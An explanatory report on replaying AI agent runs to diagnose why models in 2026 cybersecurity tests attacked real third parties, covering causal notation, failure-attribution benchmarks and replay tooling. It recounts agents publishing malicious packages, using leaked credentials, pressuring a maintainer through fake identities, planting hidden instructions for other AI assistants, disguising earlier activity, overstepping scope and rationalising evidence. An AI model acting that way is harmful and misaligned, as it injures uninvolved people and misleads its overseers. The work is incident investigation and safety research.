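# Replaying and resampling AI agent runs to find the causes of harmful actions

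## What replaying an agent's run involves, and the incidents it has been used on

Replaying an AI agent's run means taking the record of what the agent did, cutting it off at a chosen point, and having the same model continue from there, usually many times. Investigators do this after an agent has done something harmful. Replaying the run without changes shows them how often the harm follows from that point. They can also change one thing before the restart, such as a line in the instructions or the name on a web page. If the harm then becomes rarer, that is evidence that the thing they changed helped cause it.

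Two organisations used the method on real incidents in 2026 and published their findings: Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In every incident, a model working on a cybersecurity exercise attacked people or companies unconnected to the exercise, and the written record did not make clear why.

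### Agents, transcripts and prefixes

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. Given a written task, the model writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought) and then a tool call, which is text that the surrounding software executes as a command, such as running a program or fetching a web page. The software adds the result, called the tool output, to the text, and the model continues with more reasoning and another call. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, covers runs of about 10 to 34 hours without human intervention, including one with more than 2,000 actions. Anthropic numbers the actions and gives each stretch of reasoning the number of the action that follows it, so the reasoning at action 100 is what the model wrote between actions 99 and 100.

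The transcript is the full record of the agent's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. A prefix is the transcript up to a chosen point, and a continuation is the one or more turns the agent takes after the prefix in one rerun. Replay works because the model's weights stay fixed during a run and the model acts only on the text it is given, so the same prefix puts the same model back in the position it was in the first time. Long runs complicate this because the text eventually exceeds the model's input limit. The software then replaces the earlier part with a compaction summary, and the model continues from the summary. This happened twice in one of the runs Anthropic studied.

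From the same position, the model can still act differently each time. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. One different word early in a stretch of reasoning can lead to a different command, then a different output, and some hours later to a different part of the network altogether. If $x$ is the prefix and $y$ a continuation made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of that continuation is

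$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

and the harm rate of the prefix is the sum of $P(y \mid x)$ over all the continuations in which the harmful action occurs. Nobody can compute that sum, since there are far too many possible continuations. Investigators estimate it by resampling: they draw some number of continuations from the same prefix and count the harmful ones. If 9 out of 20 are harmful, the estimate is 45%, with a wide margin of error.

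The formula covers a single turn. Over several turns, tool outputs come between the model's turns, and the model does not produce them. Investigators can't send the commands to the real systems a second time, because that would repeat the attack. Anthropic therefore had another Claude model write the tool outputs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI similarly used a simulator with no internet access in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A harm rate measured over many turns therefore depends on both the agent and the simulated outputs.

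### What could explain a harmful action

Suppose an agent has the job of freeing up disk space, and it deletes a customer's database. Several explanations fit.

The harmful action may have been bad luck, in a run that took a rare turn from a position where the agent would nearly always have asked first. But an action can be very rare across a whole testing programme and still be almost certain once the model reaches a particular situation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first account, reports six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that total presumably includes a great many runs that never came near a real company's systems.

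The agent may also have been ignorant, having seen nothing that showed the database was in use. It may have been indifferent, deleting the database even though it had that information and had perhaps written it down. Anthropic calls this recklessness, a propensity to keep trying to solve the task even when that could lead to harm. The agent's reasoning may have been biased, so that it read the evidence selectively, in whatever way let the task continue. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, which Järviniemi and colleagues define as reasoning that wrongly concludes the agent's approach is safe and acceptable when it should have weighed the available evidence. Finally, the instructions may have been at fault, because nobody had put the database off limits or somebody had told the agent something false about it.

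The remedies differ greatly. An evaluator can fix a bad prompt in an afternoon, while indifference points to something in how the developer trained the model. As a small example of a prompt fix, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes later advice to its testing partners to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the claim is wrong, the model has no rule against using the internet.

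More than one of these explanations can be true of the same act. Ignorance and biased reasoning can also lead an agent to write the same thing, which causes most of the difficulty in the 2026 cases. An agent may call a live database a test copy because it doesn't know the database is live, or because it has explained away every sign that it is.

### The incidents

All the incidents happened in versions of capture the flag, a standard cybersecurity exercise. The organisers hide a piece of information, the flag, on a machine in a made-up network, and the player has to break in and retrieve it. Evaluators use such exercises to measure how dangerous a model could be if misused, so they normally switch off the filters that block hacking in the public product, as Anthropic and AISI had both done.

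Anthropic found its cases by reviewing old transcripts. It started on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The three incidents that Anthropic reported a week later came from exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. In each, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. In fact, the test machines had an open connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, so the models did not have to break out of anything. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

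Anthropic later judged the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 to be the most serious of the three. Inside the fictional company's network, the model found a document indicating that a user would regularly install a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. By about action 70, Mythos 5 had decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it. It then spent well over a thousand actions trying to get an account, looking for email addresses, phone numbers and, at one stage, money to pay for a phone number, before it succeeded. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package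 within an hour. The model was preparing another package when the session timed out.

Partway through a run by an internal research model roughly equal to Mythos 5 in ability, the environment automatically shut down the target machine, which had a 24-hour limit. The model went looking for the machine and ended up on the public internet. It used some 50,000 tokens to test whether this internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It scanned the machines around its old target, assumed they were targets set up for other competitors, and broke into one that belonged to a real company, where it downloaded files and installed a script for remote control. At action 1,238 it recognised the company as real, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it.

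Claude Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models, and its incident spans four runs of the same exercise. The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company with a working website. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag, then came across the real company and attacked that. It downloaded user records and deleted a user's account, and it stopped only when the company's server no longer responded. Its reasoning shows that it recognized the website and its users as real but still treated the site as part of the exercise. The model targeted the same company in all four runs, which already makes chance alone a poor explanation, though Anthropic does not say how many runs of that exercise stayed on target.

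In August, Anthropic found another case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon a task it had accidentally made impossible, then attacked third-party systems. Anthropic has not resampled that transcript.

The AISI incident took place between 25 and 28 July 2026. This time the agents had internet access on purpose, because AISI wanted them to be able to download tools. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs in total. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, into approving it. It also planted hidden instructions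 meant for other people's AI coding assistants. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI's conditions also make the cause harder to identify. The challenge was hard, nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in a number of runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the intended scope. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behavior in nine of 43 runs. That count does not show whether the other 34 went differently by luck or because the agent never got into the same position.

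### Why reading the transcripts was not enough

Anthropic published its first explanation on 30 July, a week after the search began. It argued that the models took real systems for part of the simulation because the prompt had ruled out internet access. It therefore described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the harness is the software that runs a model through a test). Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled experiment. It also saw some reason for optimism in the newest of the three models, an internal research model, which had stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real.

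The evidence for this explanation was what the models had written. Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings simulated, but one passage in its transcript is hard to reconcile with simple ignorance. At action 81, the model ran into PyPI's protection against bots and wrote that it "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and not okay, then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. It based this on not recognising the authorities behind the security certificates, which were genuine, and on the system clocks showing 2026, which was the correct year. Anthropic described this episode in its July report and still favoured the explanation that the model had made an honest mistake. That explanation had never fitted Opus 4.7 very well, since that model had recognised a real system and carried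 on.

A more sceptical reading in July would have helped, up to a point. Models do not write down everything that affects what they do, so an absence of doubt in the chain of thought proves little. Even a complete chain of thought would record only a single run. If it shows the words "this is simulated" followed by an attack, rereading it cannot establish whether the attack would have gone ahead without those words, because that run never took place. Automated readers have the same trouble. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems over the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged around 1% of the actions. After the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half of all the actions.

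Anthropic revised its explanation in two steps. On 31 August it tentatively named motivated reasoning and recklessness as the two main alignment failures, and still held that the test set-up had contributed. It said it did not yet know how far the models had worked out that they were on the real internet, whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs, or whether motivated reasoning was why they failed to stop. It said that resampling with targeted changes to the environment was under way.

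On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the July claim, writing that it should have avoided such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then, its researchers had read the reasoning more thoroughly, questioned the models at many points in the transcripts, examined their internal activations, and resampled from edited prefixes. They found that stronger signs that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. They also found that the internal model's decision to stop, which had seemed hopeful in July, was uncommon on replay.

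The new position is more modest than the claim that "the models knew". Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning, or that any model pursued a goal beyond its assigned task. It still considers the open connection the proximate cause. It mainly faults Mythos 5 for reading the evidence in a biased way, the internal model for a milder form of the same bias, and Opus 4.7 for assuming that it had permission to attack a company it knew to be real and hardly ever checking.

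In August, AISI wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and that its analysis so far gave a mixed picture. In October, Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI concluded that Mythos 5, which had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", had likely engaged in motivated reasoning in that incident too. AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts and discussed their findings during the investigations, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents, and AISI is giving METR access to its own transcripts for a separate review.

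Anthropic says that in practice it still trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It says resampling results are sensitive to implementation details and leave more room for interpretation. This ranking is slightly odd, because the same report had just retracted a claim for relying too heavily on the models' own words.

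## Stating the causal question before rerunning anything

A set of reruns gives investigators a count, such as 14 harmful continuations out of 20. The meaning of that count depends on what they set out to estimate, so two people can agree on the number but disagree about what it explains. A little notation prevents most of these disagreements.

### The run in symbols

Take again the agent that has to free up disk space and deletes a customer's database. At step $t$ the world around it is in some state $s_t$, which includes the files on the disk, the running programs and the clock. The agent never sees the whole state. It acts on the prefix

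$$x_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t),$$

where $o_0$ is the task, every later $o$ is a tool output, and every $a$ is an action, meaning a stretch of reasoning and the tool call that ends it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, write agent runs in much the same way. The model draws each action from its policy $\pi$, the probabilities that its weights assign to the possible actions after a given prefix. The environment $E$ then produces a new state and a new tool output:

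$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) \sim E(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Let $Z = 1$ if the harmful action occurs before the rerun ends, and $Z = 0$ otherwise. The harm rate is

$$r(x_t, s_t) = P(Z = 1 \mid x_t, s_t).$$

Investigators must decide what counts as $Z = 1$ before they start. Deleting the database, trying to delete it and failing, and writing down a plan to delete it are different events with different rates. Each is more likely to occur in a longer rerun.

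Now suppose the machine's name contains the word "test", and somebody suspects that this misled the agent. Let $x'_t$ be the same prefix with a neutral name. The effect of the name is the difference between two harm rates:

$$\Delta = r(x_t, s_t) - r(x'_t, s_t).$$

With 14 harmful continuations out of 20 under the original name and 4 out of 20 under the neutral one, the estimated effect is 50 percentage points, with wide uncertainty at that sample size. Both the edited and unedited prefixes need reruns, even though the original run's outcome is known. One harmless continuation after an edit doesn't prove that the edit made the difference, because failures often go away without one. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restarted failed office-work runs at random steps without changing anything, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

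### Three questions that sound alike

Someone who asks why an agent did something harmful may want to know why this particular run went wrong, how likely the model is to go wrong from this position, or how likely it is to go wrong across all the tasks it gets. The harm rate $r$ measures only the second of these.

The rate across all tasks is an average over positions. If investigators cut every run at a comparable point, and $P(x)$ is the share of runs that arrive there with prefix $x$, then (leaving the state out of the notation)

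$$R = \sum_x P(x)\, r(x).$$

Very different models can have the same $R$. Anthropic's overall figure of about one harmful run in 23,500 could mean that one run in 21,000 reached a position with a harm rate of 90%, or that one run in 235 reached a position with a harm rate of 1%. Resampling from the prefix of a harmful run can distinguish these cases, but it cannot estimate $R$, because the investigators picked that prefix knowing that harm followed.

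The cause of the harmful action in a single run is harder to determine than either rate. If 100 restarts were each carried out twice with the same random draws, once with the original machine name and once with the neutral one, the rates above would make 70 harmful with the original name and 20 with the neutral one. At most 20 of the 70 would have been harmful anyway, so the name made the difference in at least 50 of them (71%), and possibly in all 70. The counts don't show whether the recorded run is one of those. If the rates had been 95% and 90%, the name would have made the difference in only 5% to 11% of the runs that were harmful with the original name. "The name caused it" would then probably be false of the recorded run, even though the name did raise the rate of harmful actions.

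An action seen in a single run can easily look like a general tendency of the model. The internal research model's decision to stop looked like one until replay showed that it was uncommon.

### A feature can be common in failures and cause none of them

Without reruns, the natural way to look for a cause is to collect harmful transcripts and see what they share. In an invented example, the disk-space agent has no legitimate way to free enough space in 200 of 1,000 runs. In those 200 runs, it usually writes "this looks like a test copy", and it deletes the database half the time whether or not it writes this.

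| | Runs with the phrase | Of these, harmful | Runs without the phrase | Of these, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legitimate way to free space | 180 | 90 (50%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Legitimate way available | 80 | 1 (1.25%) | 720 | 9 (1.25%) |
| All runs | 260 | 91 (35%) | 740 | 19 (2.6%) |

The phrase appears in 91 of the 110 harmful transcripts (83%) and in only 19% of the harmless ones. Runs that contain it are about thirteen times as likely to end in harm as runs that don't. But the blocked task causes both the phrase and the deletion. Within each row, the harm rate is the same with or without the phrase, and removing the phrase before a restart would not change that rate.

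An analyst who had recorded which tasks were blocked could find this out by splitting the table, as here. That isn't possible with half a dozen incidents and no list of what else differed between the runs. In a rerun, the investigator decides whether the phrase is present, so its presence no longer depends on the difficulty of the task.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, used an existing collection of 24,000 runs to ask which channel delivers the planted instructions that lead agents into unsafe actions. Replies from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled task pairs used that channel to begin with, so the first figure alone is not evidence that the channel makes attacks more likely to succeed. After they adjusted for the type of attack and of risky behaviour, the odds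 ratio was 1.15, where 1 means no difference, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. They concluded that they could not establish an effect in either direction from these data. They also cite MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures, which reports that failures of verification "appear frequently even in successful runs".

### How well readers of transcripts find the responsible step

Most research on failed agents nevertheless relies on reading transcripts. The usual task, called failure attribution, is to identify which step in the transcript caused the run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines that step causally. A step is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded had the agent taken a correct action at that step, with everything before it unchanged and the rest of the run continuing from there. The step responsible for the failure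 is the earliest decisive error.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling them from the logs, and each marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. The definition is counterfactual, but the labels are expert opinions about what a rerun would show. The best results from language models in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

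Newer models do much better on the same logs but still miss the right step about half the time or more. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prompted five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models identified the right step in 43% to 52% of short logs (nine steps on average) and 25% to 39% of longer ones (29 steps on average). In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%.

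Real agent runs are longer than this. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 natural failures with a median length of 145 steps. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five existing methods found the exact step in 3% to 13% of them, compared with 30% to 36% on Who&When. The paper's own method reached 24%, and about 30% with GPT-5.6 Sol on a smaller sample. The two collections also cover different kinds of task, so length may not explain the whole gap. Some of the runs in Anthropic's report are roughly ten times as long as those in *LongRCA Bench*. In the Mythos 5 incident, well over a thousand actions lie between the decision to publish the package and the upload.

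Models score low partly because of the labels. Pairs of trained annotators in *LongRCA Bench* chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the correct answer for one set of failed airline-booking runs was by convention the late step at which the agent gave up. GPT-4o kept looking for an early root cause and did worse than a rule that always names the last step. Telling another model about the convention roughly doubled its accuracy, but it still did worse than the rule. A model can therefore understand a run quite well and still score badly. But if careful people disagree this much about which step was responsible, a model's confident answer shouldn't carry much weight in an incident report.

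Some recent scores are far higher, but on failures that researchers created. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting one error, so the responsible step is known for certain. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple ranker on words and word fragments, and it found 90.9% of the inserted errors in the text-only runs. The same approach found 27.1% of the errors in natural failures from another benchmark, TraceElephant. The ranker only matches text and can't work out what would have happened otherwise, so its high score suggests that inserted errors leave traces in the wording. The comparison isn't clean, because the natural runs are about four times as long and there were far fewer of them to train on. But *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop for GPT-5.6 Luna without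 any such training, from 64% on inserted errors to between 16% and 32% on the natural failures of Who&When and TraceElephant.

Models' internal activations may also contain information that their answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small open models. For one Qwen model, the classifiers identified the labelled step in 48% of short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. However, a classifier trained on labels also learns the labelling convention.

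A more basic mismatch for harmful actions is that failure attribution starts from a task that went wrong, but an agent can do harm while its task goes well. Qian and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that issues a refund when the customer had only asked where a parcel was, which delights the customer and causes no failure. Instead of starting from a failure, they reveal the transcript to the model piece by piece, record how much each piece raises the probability of the action the model eventually took, and then delete single sentences from the most influential pieces. This takes little compute because it needs no continuations. But it measures only the probability of one exact wording of the action, so it doesn't count the chance that the agent would have done the same damage with a different command.

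### The argument for an executed counterfactual

The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks the evidence about what a step contributed. Indirect signs of progress are the weakest, tracing which information fed into which decision is stronger, and changing the step and rerunning is the strongest.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp, who work at Salesforce, would turn that ranking into a requirement. Researchers already define causes counterfactually, they point out, and then mostly judge them from the transcript. One method they discuss, AgentLocate, uses the Who&When definition and states openly that its judge "does not execute" the counterfactual. They hold that anyone who claims an agent acted as it did because of something in its history should freeze the run at an intermediate state, alter only the history the agent sees, and let the same agent continue.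 They distinguish four alterations:

- Healing the history, which means correcting the agent's earlier errors in the record.
- Swapping provenance, so that the same words appear to come from a tool or a user and not from the agent itself. In one experiment they cite, such swaps changed how often models openly corrected a wrong claim by 23 to 93 percentage points.
- Substituting a placebo, meaning inert text of the same length.
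- Injecting an error, an outdated value or a compaction summary where there was none.

To see how common such evidence is, they had two language-model coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found 22 papers that change the history or state partway through a run and continue from there; the other, using a stricter boundary, found 13. The coders found one and three papers, respectively, that restore a working intermediate state and continue the same agent from it. Those counts fell to zero and two after a correction for a paper that re-executes the earlier steps instead. All these counts are rough, because the papers came from the team's own reading list and the coders read only summaries. Several other methods rerun agents from an altered step, and Causal Agent Replay comes closest to what Pakhomov and Nijkamp want, but none of the methods they examined reports how closely the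 restored run matches the original.

Their proposed reporting standard has two parts:

1. A claim of the form "the agent failed because of X in its history" needs continuations from a frozen state with X removed, replaced or credited to another source, and several of them unless replay is exact. A cheaper method is acceptable if its users have checked it on representative cases that reruns have confirmed, and if they report its calibration and uncertainty.
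2. The researchers should publish a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and the original when nobody has edited the history. A claim about one particular run requires exact agreement under the same random draws. For a claim about rates, the restored and original runs need only have similar outcome rates, within a margin set in advance.

Their own experiment shows why they insist on measuring. They saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position of the random-number generator, and when the experimenters restored that too, every copy matched the original run.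 The task's final score was the same throughout, so checking only outcomes would have hidden the fault, but the fault would not have affected an estimate of the outcome rate. The test involved no language model, so it doesn't show how much such mismatches alter a real agent's behaviour.

The paper is a short workshop position piece, and neither of its measurements meets the standard it proposes. The 2026 incident investigations don't fully meet it either, because their reruns had to use simulated tool outputs and could not be compared with the live systems. A difference between edited and unedited prefixes inside one simulator is still a valid causal result about that simulator, but there is no measurement linking that result to the recorded run.

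### Histories that could never have happened

An edited transcript may describe a history that no run could have produced. Suppose investigators cut the lines in which the disk-space agent deleted some old log files, then restart the agent. The files are still gone, but the transcript no longer includes their deletion. The agent may notice the mismatch and leave the database alone because it has begun to doubt its environment. The investigators would then attribute the change in behavior to the missing lines, when the inconsistency caused it.

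This objection holds for some edits, and the remedy depends on what the investigators want to know. A model assigns probabilities to its next action after any text, so $r(x'_t, s_t)$ is well defined even for an odd history. Changing only the text while keeping the state fixed measures what Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a controlled direct effect, the influence of what the agent is shown, given the world as it is. They concede that a corrected history paired with a world still damaged by the error is "off-support", meaning that the combination would not arise on its own.

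The total effect of an event is a different quantity, and measuring it requires restarting from before the event or changing the state to match. For example, if investigators change the machine name and restart at step 40, the prefix may still contain a remark from step 12 that this is a test machine, which the agent wrote because of the old name. The reruns will then show little effect, even though the old name may have set off the events that led to the harmful action. Restarting before the agent first sees the name avoids this problem, but the new run may never get near the database.

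Investigators can avoid much of the trouble by preferring edits that leave an ordinary history, such as replacing a machine's name with a neutral one it could as easily have had. When they have to cut something out, they can compare the result with a placebo edit that removes an irrelevant passage of the same length. If the placebo moves the harm rate just as much, the disruption is responsible, not the content. An impossible history can't show how often the model would do harm in practice, because its $P(x)$ is practically zero and it adds almost nothing to $R$, however high its harm rate.

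## Restoring the situation the agent was in

An edited prefix is informative only if everything else is the same as it was in the incident. Restoring the text is easy if somebody saved all of it. Restoring the machines takes more work, and nobody can restore the outside world, so every rerun of a 2026 incident was an approximation, though some approximations are much better than others.

### What to save

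*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) defines an agent's state at each decision as the system prompt, the tool definitions and the full message history. The tool definitions are easy to forget because they sit outside the conversation, but they are part of the model's input for every action.

The log should also include any messages the surrounding software sent to the agent, because a rerun without them would put the agent in a different situation. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises at AISI. Whenever the model sent the operator a question, the software replied "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". In the ten scenarios that had most often led to trouble in early tests, GPT-6 Astra treated this stock reply as permission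 in 44% of runs.

The log needs the exact model version, since a provider can keep a model's public name and change the weights behind it. It also needs the sampling settings, which alter the probabilities directly. Many models have a temperature setting $T$. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at $T = 1$, then at another temperature it becomes

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

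Suppose the disk-space agent's next word has a 10% chance of being "delete" and a 90% chance of being "ask". At $T = 0.5$, the probability of "delete" falls to 1.2%. A rerun at the wrong temperature could thus understate the harm rate eightfold because of a single word. Reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks before it acts, needs recording for the same reason.

A hosted model may produce different output even when all the settings are right. Shah notes that results vary even at temperature 0, because rounding errors depend on how the provider's hardware groups requests together. Some recent models don't accept a temperature setting at all. The log therefore has to contain the model's original output, because running the model again may not reproduce it.

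That includes the chain of thought, which some investigators see only as a summary written by another model. AISI had the full reasoning of every model it analysed, but it also ran some replays with summaries. In 15% to 45% of those transcripts, depending on the model, the summaries contained a refusal to continue with the task. Järviniemi and colleagues think the summarising model was refusing, not the agent. The record of the original incident also contains such a refusal. An investigator with only the summaries could easily conclude that the agent objected to the attack and then carried it out anyway.

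Compaction summaries need to be saved because they replace the earlier text in the agent's context. When Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, the share of answers acknowledging that they might fell to nearly zero after the first compaction, at about action 870. It rose to around 40% after the second, at about action 1,690. A rerun from action 1,700 that used the full earlier text instead of the summary might therefore go quite differently from the original run.

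An agent's situation includes files, running programs, clocks and databases as well as text. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every model call, tool call and routing decision with its input and output. Chawla and Koul warn that replay from these records is faithful only if each output depended only on the recorded input, which isn't the case for a tool that reads a clock or a database. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also saves the starting state, the configuration and the order of events, which can vary when agents work in parallel.

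Recording takes little time or storage. In Chronicle it added 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per call, although the tests used six small, self-made incidents. Redaction is a less obvious problem. Chronicle removes secrets before it stores anything, which is good security practice, but an agent that found and used a password can't be restarted from a log that lacks it. AISI and Anthropic dealt with this by letting a small number of researchers work on unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones.

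### Four ways to rerun

A one-turn rerun takes the fewest resources. The investigators feed in the prefix, read the tool call that the model writes, and execute nothing. Everything the model sees comes from the original run, which no other method can guarantee once the agent starts to act. Anthropic reran single turns from points just before the harmful steps, such as action 67 of the Mythos 5 run, where the model committed to its plan. But a one-turn rerun ends before the tool call has any consequences. If the disk-space agent would look at the database once more and delete it on the following turn, the investigators would count the rerun as harmless.

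With simulated tool outputs, investigators can follow the agent for 5, 10 or 50 turns, but each turn requires at least two model calls, and invented text makes up a growing share of the transcript.

Restoring a snapshot avoids having to invent the results of the agent's commands, because the agent gets back its own machine as it was at the chosen step and the commands really run. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) stress in *DeltaBox* that files and running programs have to be restored together, because a program left running after the files are rolled back still holds in memory contents that are no longer on the disk. Restoring a whole virtual machine took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds with the two existing systems they measured. Copying the files back and re-executing the agent's earlier actions took 14.2 seconds, about half of it spent on the re-execution. Their own system takes about two milliseconds.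 That speed matters for training, where agents restart constantly, but an investigator who wants 300 restarts could accept 14.2 seconds each, or 71 minutes in total. Re-executing a run of 2,000 actions would take far longer.

SymTrace, a system built by Luan and colleagues, restores the agent's situation without a snapshot. It restarts the agent software from the beginning, intercepts each model and tool call, and returns the recorded result until it reaches the chosen step, after which everything runs live. On 536 failed web tasks, this reproduced the same failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% when the task was run again from the start. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the replay reused two or three recorded steps and about 26 when it reused nine or more. This is encouraging for incident work, where the replayed portion can run to hundreds of actions, although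 nobody has tested the method at that length.

The remaining option is to rebuild the scenario and let the model run from the start. Anthropic did this because an agent rerun from a prefix has already misbehaved in the text it continues from, and may carry on partly for that reason. A rebuilt scenario shows whether the model reaches that point by itself, so its harm rate is closer to the overall rate $R$ than to the harm rate of one prefix. It isn't a neutral estimate of $R$, because the model running Anthropic's scenarios actively tries to draw out bad behaviour, and Anthropic expects the resulting rates to be higher than a fixed environment would produce.

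| Way to rerun | Cost | What stays faithful | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, no tools executed | One model call per sample | Everything the model reads | How likely is this next step from here? |
| Many turns, simulated tool outputs | At least two model calls per turn | The prefix, but not what comes after it | Does the agent go through with the harm or back out? |
| Restored snapshot | Saving the state in advance, then one model call per turn | The prefix and the investigators' own machines | The same, for harm that stays on those machines |
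| Rebuilt scenario, run from the start | Design work, then a long run per sample | The type of situation | How often does the model get into trouble by itself? |

Most of AISI's rebuilt scenarios open with a ready-made compaction summary, so the model starts deep into a job without having done the earlier work. One published example lists 21 numbered failed attempts over more than 19 hours, and the model continues from there. This saves a day of computing per run and lets the researchers decide exactly what information the model has. But because the scenario's designers chose the starting point, these runs don't show how often a real run would reach it. GPT-6 Astra also took unsanctioned actions in scenarios without such summaries, but Souly and colleagues warn that the rates with and without summaries are not comparable.

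### Why nobody can go back into the real systems

A snapshot covers only machines that the investigators control, and the harm in the 2026 incidents happened on other people's machines. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that returns an agent and its working files to any earlier step, but they note that it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. Shah excludes real tools with side effects. Chawla and Koul advise pointing a destructive tool at a sandbox when it runs live.

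Sending the commands again would repeat the attack, and it still would not restore the original situation. The malicious package is gone from PyPI, and the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code would presumably react differently to a second attempt. Ordinary web services also change. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, a request to Wikipedia that had originally succeeded returned an error for too many requests, and the run diverged from the original.

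Systems under the investigators' own control can also disappear. To faithfully rerun the early part of the internal research model's incident, investigators would have to make the target machine disappear at the same point as in the original run. After its incident, AISI ended all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Containment has to come first, but ending a run erases the memory of any programs the agent had running unless somebody takes a snapshot beforehand.

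In principle, investigators could combine methods by restoring the fictional network from a snapshot and simulating only the outside world. AISI instead executed no tool calls in any of its replays and had a model write every reply.

### Reruns with simulated tool outputs

For its multi-turn reruns, Anthropic cut the transcript at the chosen action, edited the preceding tool output or inserted a new turn, and let the model continue while the other Claude model supplied the tool outputs. A grader then labelled the continuation. The reruns lasted only five turns from actions 58 and 67 of the Mythos 5 run, and up to ten from the point where the internal model had stopped its attack. Anthropic acknowledges that neither its insertions nor its simulated outputs perfectly reproduce the original environment.

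AISI departed further from the original text so that it could run the agent for longer. Järviniemi and colleagues took the transcript from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and compacted it using the original evaluation's process. The resulting summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real systems, so they replaced these with neutral words, such as "people" for "personas".

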